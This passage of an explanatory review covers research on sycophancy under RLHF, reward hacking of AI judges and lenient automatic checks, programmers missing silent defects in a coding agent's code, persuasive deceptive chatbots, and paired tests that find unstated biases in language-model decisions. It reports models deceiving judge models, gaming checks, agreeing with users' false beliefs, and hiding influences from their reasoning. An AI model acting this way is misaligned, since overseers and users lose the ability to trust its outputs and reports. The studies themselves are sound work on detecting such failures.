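Removing a direction from the activations could not reduce agreement with mistaken users here without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other harm. In signal detection terms, this looks like a change of criterion. But better sensitivity is possible, since Skywork-Qwen-8B sided with mistaken users much less often than Skywork-Qwen-0.6B did, and with correct users more often.

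Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training turns such a bias into behaviour. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with a user's false belief scores the same amount, g, above every answer that corrects it. Then

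new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × g)

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time before training, and g is 1. After training, it agrees 40% of the time if β = 1 and 65% of the time if β = 2. If g is negative, the same training makes the model more truthful. If the model never agreed with the false belief before training, training has nothing to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took many questions in which the user held a false belief and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidate answers increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the rest.

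RLHF doesn't always make models less truthful. OpenAI reported, for example, that GPT-4 repeated fewer misconceptions after it. But *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) found that truthfulness fell by 25% on average in four models with at most 7 billion parameters. Most of that drop came from an earlier step, in which the models imitated answers that raters had preferred. Raters' tastes can therefore influence a model even without a flawed reward model.

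Some raters may reward agreement because they find it more supportive. Others may share the user's misconception, so the agreeing answer looks correct to them, as a believable conclusion does in a syllogism. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own questions than when someone else rates them.

They also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making such answers more common. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model might learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

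Sycophancy also makes it risky to check an answer by questioning it. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models treat a request to reconsider as evidence that they were wrong. A user who asks "are you sure?" and gets a new answer can't tell whether the model found an error or gave in. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), rebuttals with more reasoning persuaded models more often, whether or not the reasoning was correct. Models corrected more errors overall when they judged the competing answers than when a user pushed back.

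### AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models to grade answers because they are cheaper than people and don't tire, but models have different weaknesses. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of persuasive arguments with people's and found only slight agreement. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and to staying on topic, and less to novelty and emotion. Answers from a model trained to satisfy an AI judge may therefore have flaws that a person would notice, but they may also be full of authoritative-looking detail.

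LLM judges that reason before giving a score seem better at first. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models against judges that reasoned first and judges that scored answers immediately, using a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. Training against the judges that scored immediately raised those judges' scores but eventually lowered the stronger model's, while training against the judges that reasoned first raised both.

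But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the trained models had learned to deceive the stronger model as well. They would otherwise have reported a success. One small model even beat much better ones, including Gemini 2.5, at creative writing on a public benchmark that uses another AI judge.

### Rewards that a program can check

One response is to stop rewarding human approval. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, such as by comparing it with a known solution or running code against tests. If the program never accepts a wrong answer, q is zero and only accuracy raises the reward.

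This works for problems with an exact check, including many in mathematics, but no program can determine whether legal advice is sound or a summary is fair. A check on the final answer also doesn't test the reasoning, so a model can still earn the reward with an invalid argument that happens to reach the correct answer.

An automatic check that is too lenient brings the problem back. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the training reward was automatic, and the models learned to write wrong programs that passed easy tests. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes models that had to find the rule behind some labelled examples but often listed each example's label instead. The checking program accepted these lists because it checked only the labels. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), researchers deliberately weakened an exact check, and training on an overly lenient version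 produced worse true performance in every replication. Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF, warned in November 2026 that AI systems are learning to game their grading.

Not every flaw in a check does damage, though. Some researchers have found that models merely keep the errors they already made, and others that training amplifies them. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) investigated why these findings differ, using a tiny model that learned 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the check accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

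| | Accepted answers that were wrong | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| **A different wrong answer for each problem** | 2.5% | 97% |
| **The same wrong answer for all 64** | 16% | 84% |

Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When the check accepted a wrong answer on only one problem, training on the other 63 penalised that answer, and the model mostly stopped giving it. When the check accepted it on every problem, training did not penalise it. Training thus tends to remove the effects of a check's isolated mistakes, but not of mistakes shared across problems. The model was very small, and whether errors rose or fell overall also depended on the training settings, but the difference between isolated and shared mistakes appeared at every setting where training worked.

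Developers can look for such flaws before any model trains on a check. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes testing the check on many deliberately faulty answers. Another approach is to add a reward model or an AI judge to assess whether the answer does what the user wanted. This uses more computing power, according to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026). It also brings back a grader that a model can fool. When developers can't fix everything, they should start with wrong answers that the model already gives to many different questions. In the multiplication experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of flaws from the check led to accuracies up to 38 points apart.

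## How well people catch hidden errors in model output

The raters in Wen and colleagues' RLHF experiments only had to decide whether an answer was right. People who use AI at work usually check its output as part of a larger task. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this more ordinary situation by having 36 programmers work with a coding agent, a language model that writes and edits code files on its own.

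Each programmer did six short tasks in Python, such as working out how much each member of an organisation owed. The agent wrote the code, and the programmer could read it, change it, run it on examples or ask the agent about it. The code had to pass automatic checks before the programmer could hand in the task. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality, so code that passed could still be wrong.

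The researchers controlled whether the agent's first version was correct. Each programmer did two tasks of each type, and the order varied from person to person.

| | Agent's code | Automatic checks | How the programmer could find the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No defect** | Correct | Pass | There was none |
| **Silent defect** | Wrong | Pass | By reading the code closely or testing the right case |
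| **Visible defect** | Wrong | Fail | A comment beside the failed checks pointed it out |

A silent defect is a fault in finished work that passes the visible checks. The programmers fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects that had usable results.

There is no comparable rate for visible defects, because programmers had to get the checks to pass before they could move on. Dissanayake and colleagues report that people readily identified these defects, but a failed check with an explanation next to it is hard to miss. The visible defects were also cruder. In the task about members' bills, the visible defect made the program return nothing, while the silent one made it mishandle refunds. The experiment therefore shows that people miss many silent defects, but not how much more often they would catch the same defect if it made a check fail. The paper also doesn't report how often programmers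 wrongly suspected correct code, so nobody can calculate the programmers' sensitivity.

The silent defects varied greatly in difficulty:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conflicts** | Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| **Attendance** | Lists people in only one class, even if they went to several | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
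| **Equipment** | Gives a machine's first listed status instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| **Waitlist** | Keeps a person's first listed request instead of their earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| **Tags** | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| **Billing** | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The defect in Conflicts was a single extra character. The code compared two times with "<=" instead of "<", so a class that ended at 10:00 and another that started at 10:00 became one long class. Only one of 12 programmers fixed it, while nine fixed the refunds. With six different defects, the average could easily have been well above or below 39%.

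### Where the checking broke down

In the Billing task, an approved charge should add to a member's total, a refund should reduce it, and a cancelled charge should not count. The agent's code treated refunds as cancellations. If a member paid $40 and then got a full refund, the total should have been $0, but the code gave $40.

A programmer who tested the code had to get through five steps to fix this, and could fail at any of them:

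1. Do some checking beyond the automatic checks, which the code had passed.
2. Test something specific to the task. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to "check" its work, wouldn't necessarily expose the problem.
3. Choose a test that reaches the defect. Trying a cancelled charge is sensible, but the code handled those correctly. Trying a charge with an equal refund would work.
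4. Look at the $40 and realise that it should be $0.
5. Correct the code and make sure that the correction works.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far the programmers got in all six tasks. These are the points at which they failed on the 43 silent defects that they didn't fix:

| What happened | Number of defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Did only general checks | 23 |
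| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

The programmers found it much harder to think of the right test than to understand its result. Laziness explains few of these failures, since they did some extra checking on 65 of the 71 tasks, but much of that checking couldn't have revealed the defect. When a test did produce evidence of the defect, they recognised it 30 times out of 35.

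One programmer noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, checked, and saw the code fail. Another ran the example and the automatic checks, and "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Others asked the agent to handle unusual cases or to write the tests itself. Having the agent write tests can work if the programmer understands what they cover, but it leaves part of the checking to the same model that made the error. In Kumaran and colleagues' trivia experiment, the model was worse at detecting its own mistakes than any other kind, which is a reason for caution.

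### Confident and wrong

After each task, the programmers rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. They gave a 4 or a 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they had failed to fix a silent defect.

The programmers were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect. In the first three tasks, their average confidence was 4.30 for fixed defects and 4.12 for the others, and in the last three it was 4.22 and 3.94. In between, they saw how their first three solutions had done, but their average confidence on tasks with silent defects fell only from 4.17 to 4.09. A manager will therefore learn very little by asking programmers whether they are sure about a piece of code.

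The programmers also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and these ratings were more informative. The average was 4.14 for silent defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on average, for the one they caught. The ratings were much less useful for comparing different people, because people may use the scale differently. They may also overstate how well the programmers could judge their own checking, since someone who has just found a defect has good reason to think they checked carefully.

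Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Slower checking may well catch more errors, but some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect after finding it. More time didn't guarantee success. Almost everyone failed the Conflicts task, which took 8.7 minutes on average, while most people succeeded at the Billing task, which took 6.1 minutes, the shortest average of the six tasks.

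Employers couldn't easily detect poor checking by monitoring how busy people look. Programmers who fixed a silent defect went without typing for 62% of the task, compared with 43% for those who didn't fix one, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Recordings of eye movements, heart rate and breathing didn't reliably show who would miss a defect either.

### After a visible failure

Before the main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said that a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to check more. The researchers therefore tested whether a visible defect made programmers more likely to catch a silent one later.

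| Position of the silent defect within its round | Fixed |
|---|---|
| **Before the visible defect** | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| **Immediately after the visible defect** | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| **After the visible defect, with a correct task in between** | 1 of 11 (9.1%) |

(These add up to 27 instead of 28 because the paper's figures are inconsistent by one.)

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure briefly makes people more careful and that one success restores their trust. This is plausible but doesn't fully explain the numbers. If the extra caution had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, its level before any visible failure, but it fell to 9.1%. Perhaps recovering from a failure and then seeing the agent succeed makes people more trusting than they were at the start, but chance is at least as likely an explanation. The 11 tasks in the last row came from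 only six people, and the mix of tasks differed between rows. The difference between the last two rows remained significant after an adjustment for task difficulty (p = 0.020), but the researchers call the result suggestive.

In the experiment, a comment told programmers what was wrong, so they could fix the problem without investigating much. Someone at work who has to spend an hour finding the cause of a crash might stay suspicious for longer.

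Programmers seem to have benefited more from seeing their results after the first round. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They did extra checks on about the same share of these tasks in both rounds (about 92% and 91%), but got better at choosing what to test and at recognising a wrong result. Some of this improvement may be specific to experiments. One programmer who had failed a task in the first round began to suspect "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. The 28% rate is probably closer to what happens when people have no particular reason to distrust an agent, although another programmer said that the tasks felt unimportant and that a serious job would get more checking.

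### Fluent and friendly answers

Programmers can run code to see what it does, but someone who asks a chatbot about medicine or history often has only the text to go on, so fluent prose may influence their judgement more.

Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarises an experiment by the university's communication scientists, in which users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. Eloquence apparently made up for the errors, but the systems differed in both style and accuracy, so the equal ratings don't show why. Users may have missed the errors, or noticed some and forgiven them because they enjoyed the conversation.

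*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people thought they were helping to test a health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list and got an incorrect answer from a chatbot that was either more or less conversational. People found the more conversational chatbot's answers more credible. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, which many readers would call an obvious error. A conversational style may therefore make people more likely to miss some fairly obvious errors as well as plausible ones.

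Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones or just more willing to believe both. Some participants could click a button to see whether evidence supported the answer, and nearly half of them did. Only those who clicked trusted the chatbot less, and a small warning icon had no such effect. This is encouraging, but users also need to keep trusting correct answers, which the experiment couldn't test.

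Length can have an effect similar to that of a friendly style. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) in which longer answers made users more confident even when the answers were less accurate. Phrases such as "I am sure" also increased users' trust. In an experiment at Aalborg University with 24 participants, people also rated confident answers as more credible. But a few lost trust when the chatbot sounded very sure and couldn't support what it wrote, so an overconfident tone can also alert people to an error.

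A model can mislead people even more if someone instructs it to argue for a falsehood. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments in which a total of 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The model had instructions to argue for or against the theory. It changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, and arguing for the truth gave it no consistent advantage. People who talked to the model promoting the conspiracy rated it more informative and collaborative than the others rated the model debunking it, and they reported more trust in AI afterwards.

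MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which deceptive explanations from a model made people believe false information more than they did without AI. These explanations could also be more persuasive than honest ones.

These experiments show that people can't count on a false explanation feeling wrong. The models were deceptive by design, so the results don't measure how often ordinary chatbots mislead people. Costello and colleagues also found that the model became far less effective at promoting conspiracies when told to use only accurate information, and that correcting the false claims afterwards could undo their effect.

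### Contradictions that evaluators missed

In a study by Oliveira and colleagues, three academics evaluated four chatbots' answers to 23 questions without knowing which chatbot had written each answer. Two analysts also evaluated the answers, then compared their judgements with those of the academics. The academics had trouble detecting contradictions and subtle biases, and they tended to reward long answers and long lists of references, whether or not the references were relevant.

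The last six questions were deliberately misleading. One was about changes to a UNESCO charter on AI education that doesn't exist. Google's Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter but then listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators reported a problem. In another case, Mistral's Le Chat helped plan a trip to Japan in mid-May. It recommended three cherry blossom festivals held at other times of year, and mentioned only at the end that the blossom is usually over by mid-May. Evaluators rarely complained about misplaced information of this kind.

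The analysts' example of bias was an answer about Brazilians who move to Portugal. Gemini stated that immigrants there can face negative stereotypes, citing only a blog post, but the evaluators still scored the answer positively. The statement may well be true, but a single blog post is very weak evidence about how a whole country treats immigrants.

The evaluators also disagreed with each other. On one question about catching a train to a meeting, one evaluator gave the answer the lowest possible score for relevance because it contained no actual timetable. Another made the same complaint but gave a middling score, and the third gave the highest score without comment. Many scores seemed to reflect a general impression of the answer, even for specific criteria such as consistency or correctness.

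The study had only three evaluators, so it can illustrate how errors get past readers but can't measure how often they do. Some of the errors are also debatable. Gemini's list covered changes that UNESCO had made in the same field, so some users might have found it a helpful extra. Dissanayake and colleagues' silent defects don't have this problem, because each one breaks a written requirement.

### Automation bias and the "AI" label

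Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for independent evidence. It is closely related to complacency, in which people monitor a system less because it has been reliable. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 AI users, one of whom described examining a system's work at first, then becoming "mindless" once it seemed to be doing a good job.

Complacency can start as a sensible response to experience. Suppose an agent gets 49 of 50 tasks right, and a programmer gives it ten tasks a week. In most weeks, even perfect checking would find nothing wrong. A programmer who checks less will see no immediate harm, especially if the remaining errors are silent.

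Automation can also leave people less able to check its output. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that when machines take over routine work, the people who now supervise them lose the practice that would help them step in when something goes wrong. One interviewee said "my coding skills are getting rusty" from generating everything with AI.

The experiment can't establish that automation bias is why programmers failed to fix the 43 silent defects. They might have missed the same defects in a colleague's code, because a misplaced "<=" looks right no matter who wrote it. To isolate automation bias, researchers would have to show people identical work and change only who or what they think produced it.

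Euro Security's *When machines seem more credible than humans*, a trade press report, describes a study by the University of Waterloo and University College London in which people found answers from AI systems more credible than human answers with identical content. They tended to regard the machine as more neutral, precise and competent. But an AI label can also reduce trust. In an experiment on the safety of nanoparticles in sunscreen, people trusted a scientist more than a chatbot. The label's effect may depend on the subject and on which human the AI is compared with, since a scientist is more impressive than an anonymous stranger.

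These studies measured how credible people found an answer, which is only indirectly related to whether they catch its errors. A reviewer might distrust AI and still miss a mistake, or trust it and check anyway. A more direct test would give reviewers the same flawed work under different labels and count the errors they correct.

### Whether expertise helps

Programmers who knew Python better fixed more of the silent defects. The groups are based on how the programmers rated their own skills.

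| Python skills | Number of people | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Beginner** | 6 | 16.7% |
| **Intermediate** | 23 | 39.1% |
| **Advanced** | 7 | 57.1% |

The correlation was moderate (0.34, p = 0.041), and the beginner and advanced groups were very small, so the exact percentages could easily change in a larger study. The pattern makes sense, though, because someone who has written a lot of Python is more likely to think of the case that breaks the code. The advanced programmers still missed more than 40% of the defects. The less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident, so it is risky to rely on them to ask for help.

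Dissanayake and colleagues found no measurable difference in thoroughness or in the number of defects fixed between people who often delegated work to AI agents and people who rarely did. This may be another case of missing feedback. Someone who uses an agent every day sees its obvious failures, but may never hear about the silent defects they let through.

Expertise in one field may not help people much in catching errors in another. Oliveira and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who know more about AI are less prone to automation bias. Yet their own evaluators overlooked errors, even though they studied communication and technology and knew the purpose of the experiment. Many of the questions were about other subjects, where a background in communication research is little help. For example, one was about refunds from a Portuguese bus company for a delay, and Le Chat replied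 with rules for flights.

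## Finding unstated biases by changing one detail at a time

Researchers use paired tests to find biases that show up only across many cases. They give a decision-maker two versions of each case that differ in one detail, then compare the decisions. If the detail is irrelevant, both versions should get equally favourable decisions overall.

### Job applications under two names

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 made-up résumés. They usually sent four per job, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, one résumé had a name found mostly among White Americans, such as Emily Walsh, and the other had one found mostly among Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington. They assigned the names at random, so the two groups of applicants were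 equally qualified on average.

Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A White name helped about as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to nearly 11% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

The results look less dramatic from the employers' side:

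| Employer's response | Share of advertisements |
|---|---|
| **Called nobody** | 83% |
| **Called equal numbers from both groups** | about 5% |
| **Favoured White names** | 8.4% |
| **Favoured Black names** | 3.5% |

Any employer who favoured a White name could have given a good reason, because the résumés for each job differed. Some would have made the same choice with the names swapped. But the quality of the résumés can't explain why employers favoured White names more than twice as often as Black ones, because the names were assigned at random. The evidence of bias is this imbalance across many decisions, so an employer won't find it by reviewing a single one.

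Paired tests also avoid a problem in studying bail decisions, which is that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Bertrand and Mullainathan could show that names influenced employers without knowing which applicants would have been good at the job. But their test couldn't show which decisions were wrong. It also measured only callbacks, not job offers, and some employers may not have noticed the names.

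Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a much larger version with 83,643 applications to 108 big companies. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. The gap of 2.1 percentage points is similar to those in other recent studies, but it is proportionally smaller than usual, at 9% of the contact rate for Black names, because employers contacted far more applicants overall.

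The researchers also wanted to know which companies were responsible, so they aimed to send each company 1,000 applications, spread over 125 jobs in different counties. Even then, a simple comparison of 500 applicants with 500 others has a margin of error of roughly five points either way, so a gap of two points at one company could easily be chance. Kline and colleagues therefore combined each company's results with the pattern across all of them. They identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black names, and they expect no more than about one of these to be a mistake. They also estimate that there was discrimination in at least 7% of the individual jobs, although eight applications per job are far too few to tell which ones.

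They found that employers contacted men and women equally often overall, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An investigator who looked only at the overall average would have concluded that gender made no difference. The gender gap varied more between companies than the race gap did, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points compared with 1.9.

### Counting flipped decisions

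Language models are easier to test than employers. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would become suspicious, but a model can judge each version in a separate conversation, so the versions can be identical apart from the detail being tested. Even then, the detail doesn't cause every difference in judgement, because models usually choose their words partly at random and may decide differently when given exactly the same case twice.

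Random flips should go in each direction about equally often. McNemar's test, a statistical test from 1947, therefore checks whether significantly more decisions flip one way than the other. Suppose a bank gives a model 1,000 loan applications, each once with a woman's name and once with a man's:

| | Approves the man | Rejects the man |
|---|---|---|
| **Approves the woman** | 400 | 60 |
| **Rejects the woman** | 25 | 515 |

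The model approves 460 of the women and 425 of the men, a difference of 3.5 percentage points. In 915 pairs it made the same decision twice, so these pairs say nothing about which name it prefers. The test uses only the 85 flips:

χ² = (flips one way − flips the other way)² ÷ all flips

χ² = (60 − 25)² ÷ (60 + 25) = 35² ÷ 85 = 14.4

If flips were equally likely in both directions, χ² would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and 14.4 less than 0.02% of the time. So the bank can be fairly sure that the name matters.

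Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the bank had compared 1,000 women with 1,000 different men and found the same two approval rates as in the paired test, chance alone would produce a difference that large more than 10% of the time. Most of that uncertainty comes from differences between the applicants, which pairing removes.

McNemar's test can still miss a bias that runs in both directions. If a model favoured women for small loans and men for large ones, there might be 40 flips each way, and χ² would be zero. The bank would have to test small and large loans separately to find the bias.

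### Searching for biases that nobody has suggested

A paired test can find only the biases that someone thinks to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search. They were looking for unverbalized biases, meaning factors that shift a model's decisions but that the model doesn't give as a reason in its chain of thought. They searched in seven steps:

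1. They sorted the applications for a task into ten groups of similar texts and picked three from each, to get a small but varied sample.
2. They showed these 30 applications to a language model and asked which factors might sway a biased person. It suggested between 131 and 260 per task, such as the applicant's gender or how formal the writing was. It never saw the decisions of the models being tested.
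3. For each factor, another model wrote two versions of every application, one with the factor and one without it (or with its opposite). A third model rated samples of these pairs, and the researchers dropped any factor for which more than a quarter of the pairs seemed to change something else that mattered.
4. They asked the model being tested to decide on the original applications, and dropped every factor that it cited as a reason in more than 30% of its answers.
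5. They gave it the paired versions, starting with about 200 pairs per factor and doubling the number at each stage. Whenever its decision flipped, another model checked whether the reasoning cited the factor. They dropped the factor if more than 30% of these answers cited it.
6. They used McNemar's test on the flips, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of factors.
7. They stopped testing a factor early if the evidence was already strong enough, or if it had less than a 1% chance of ever becoming so.

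Testing many factors produces false alarms, which is why the stricter threshold is needed. If a bank tests 100 factors that make no difference, about five will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 100 tests each factor has to pass at 0.05%, which requires a χ² above 12.1. The invented result of 14.4 would still pass.

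Checking the results repeatedly also raises the risk of a false positive, so Arcuschin and colleagues demand stronger evidence at the earlier stages. With 100 factors, their rule amounts to a χ² threshold of 12.1 divided by the share of the applications tested so far. A χ² of 14.4 would pass if the bank had only those 1,000 applications. If the bank had 2,000, the threshold at the halfway point would be 24.2, and testing would have to continue. Stopping early cut the cost of the whole study by about a third, to roughly $5,000.

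### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B; OpenAI's GPT-4.1; Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4; xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast; and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The models judged 1,336 résumés for a software job, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications.

The search found 52 unverbalized biases, with an average effect of 3.4 percentage points. Many are the same bias tested in different ways, such as by changing an applicant's first name or pronouns. Merging these leaves 31 combinations of model, task and type of bias. The table shows how many models had each bias and the size of the effect in percentage points.

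| Applicants favoured | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 5 models (2.8–5.1) | 5 models (1.5–2.8) | 3 models (2.6–6.0) |
| **Ethnic minorities** | 5 models (2.7–5.1) | 2 models (2.0–6.0) | 4 models (2.6–5.8) |
| **Members of minority religions** | – | 1 model (3.7) | – |
| **People who wrote flawless English** | – | 3 models (2.1–4.8) | – |
| **People who wrote formally** | – | 2 models (3.3–4.4) | – |
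| **Spanish speakers** | 1 model (4.0) | – | – |

The models' racial bias ran in the opposite direction to that of the employers in the résumé experiments. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training models not to discriminate against disadvantaged groups may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this.

Claude Sonnet 4 showed the religious bias, approving loans 3.7 percentage points more often when applicants belonged to a minority religion. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, the model called the debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem in one, but said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the other. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the answers where its decision flipped.

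In another pair, the same model assessed a loan application from a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model rejected it, citing possible fraud because janitors usually earn far less. When it described him as African American, the model called the income strong and approved the loan. A loan officer who read only the rejection would probably find it sensible, because the income does look suspicious, and would have to read both answers to see the problem.

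A short list of unverbalized biases can mean that a model is unbiased or that it is open about its biases. Grok 4.1 Fast had only three, but it commented on applicants' backgrounds much more openly than the other models. In university admissions, it cited one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. The search dropped that factor for Grok because any influence it had wasn't hidden, so Grok's short list doesn't show that it was the fairest model.

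Reading a model's reasoning does reveal most of what influences it. Arcuschin and colleagues compared two related models on loan decisions and report that each cited about 97% of the factors that significantly affected its decisions. Many of these were presumably legitimate, such as the applicant's income. A model can also openly cite a factor that has a large effect. In a hiring test, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, and the model cited it in 79% of its answers. But a company that reads the reasoning may still miss some of the influences it would be most embarrassed to discover.

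### Changing only one thing

It is hard to write two versions that differ in only one respect. The quality check removed 42% of the factors, including nearly two-thirds of those for hiring. To test whether a prestigious university helps an applicant, the model that wrote the variants replaced a community college with Harvard, but it also changed a two-year degree into a four-year one. To make an applicant seem older, it added many years of work experience.

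Some flawed pairs got past the check. One example offered as evidence that Gemma 3 27B prefers formal writing is a pair of loan applications for a holiday. In the casual version, the applicant wants to "just relax and have some great times". In the formal version, the holiday will let the applicant's family recharge too. The model may have preferred a family holiday to a solo one, whatever the style. The check also had limited validation. One of the researchers rated 75 pairs, and the automatic ratings were within one point of theirs on a five-point scale in 80% of cases, but a single point can decide whether a pair counts as acceptable.

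Other details have two meanings that rewording can't separate. Speaking Spanish is a skill, but in the United States it also suggests that an applicant may be Hispanic. In a follow-up with 200 résumés and four models, fluent Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while the effects of French and German ranged from −2.5 to +2. Speaking French or German is also a skill, so this suggests the models were responding partly to ethnicity. But the samples were small, and none of these results met the strict threshold of the main search.

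The 30% limit on citations is arbitrary, though moving it wouldn't change much. Models tended to cite a factor either rarely or most of the time, and only 11% of the rates for ordinary answers were between 20% and 40%. Deciding what counts as a citation is a bigger weakness. The model that judged this agreed with humans on 84 of 100 answers, and it more often reported a citation that wasn't there than missed a real one. The rules also count an answer as citing an applicant's background if it calls that background irrelevant. Both problems inflate the citation rate, so the search misses some hidden biases. The limit also lets a bias count as unstated when the model sometimes cites the factor. Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in about one in eight of the relevant answers, so someone who read enough of them might have noticed the bias.

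### How many biases the search misses

At its usual sample sizes, the search has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about four or five points and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones, so it must miss many biases of the average size it reports. When the researchers ran it five times on Gemma 3 12B with the loan applications, it found a gender bias every time but an ethnic bias only twice. No two runs gave opposite results. The search also can't find a bias that the model in the second step doesn't suggest.

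The researchers tried to measure the detection rate by secretly instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants and hide the bias. The search found 34 of the 40 biases. This is encouraging, but a natural bias of three points is much harder to detect than these, because the instructions told the model to *always* approve one kind of applicant and reject the other.

The strict search by Arcuschin and colleagues makes their list of biases incomplete, but it doesn't justify describing their effect sizes as lower bounds. If anything, strictness makes the reported effects too large, because a borderline effect is more likely to pass a high threshold when chance has exaggerated it. However, the evidence that the effects exist is better than one of the paper's figures suggests. A third of the 95% confidence intervals include zero, but the intervals are too wide because the researchers calculated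 them with a method meant for two separate groups, which ignores the pairing.

It's also unclear how large these effects would be for real applicants. A language model wrote the loan and university applications from public data, which may be why one applicant is a janitor with a six-figure income. The résumés were real, but some were from schoolteachers being considered for a software job. A small bias mostly affects borderline applicants, so the gap would be larger at a bank with many of them than at one where nearly all applicants were clearly good or clearly bad.

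### Preferences that may be reasonable

Arcuschin and colleagues don't assume that every bias they find is unfair. When they adapted an earlier study of bias to loan applications and tested 281 factors on Gemma 2 9B, they reported only one bias that the model didn't verbalize, a preference for people who wanted to borrow less relative to their income. (The p-value of 0.001 doesn't seem to meet the study's threshold.) Any sensible lender would share that preference.

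Preferring women or an ethnic minority is much harder to defend when everything else in the application is identical. It is less clear whether preferring formal writing is justified. Formal writing is probably a poor predictor of whether someone will repay a loan, but a bank could check this by comparing repayment records. A paired test can't replace that check, because it shows only that a factor changes decisions, not whether using it makes them better or worse.

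### Realistic prompts bring biases back

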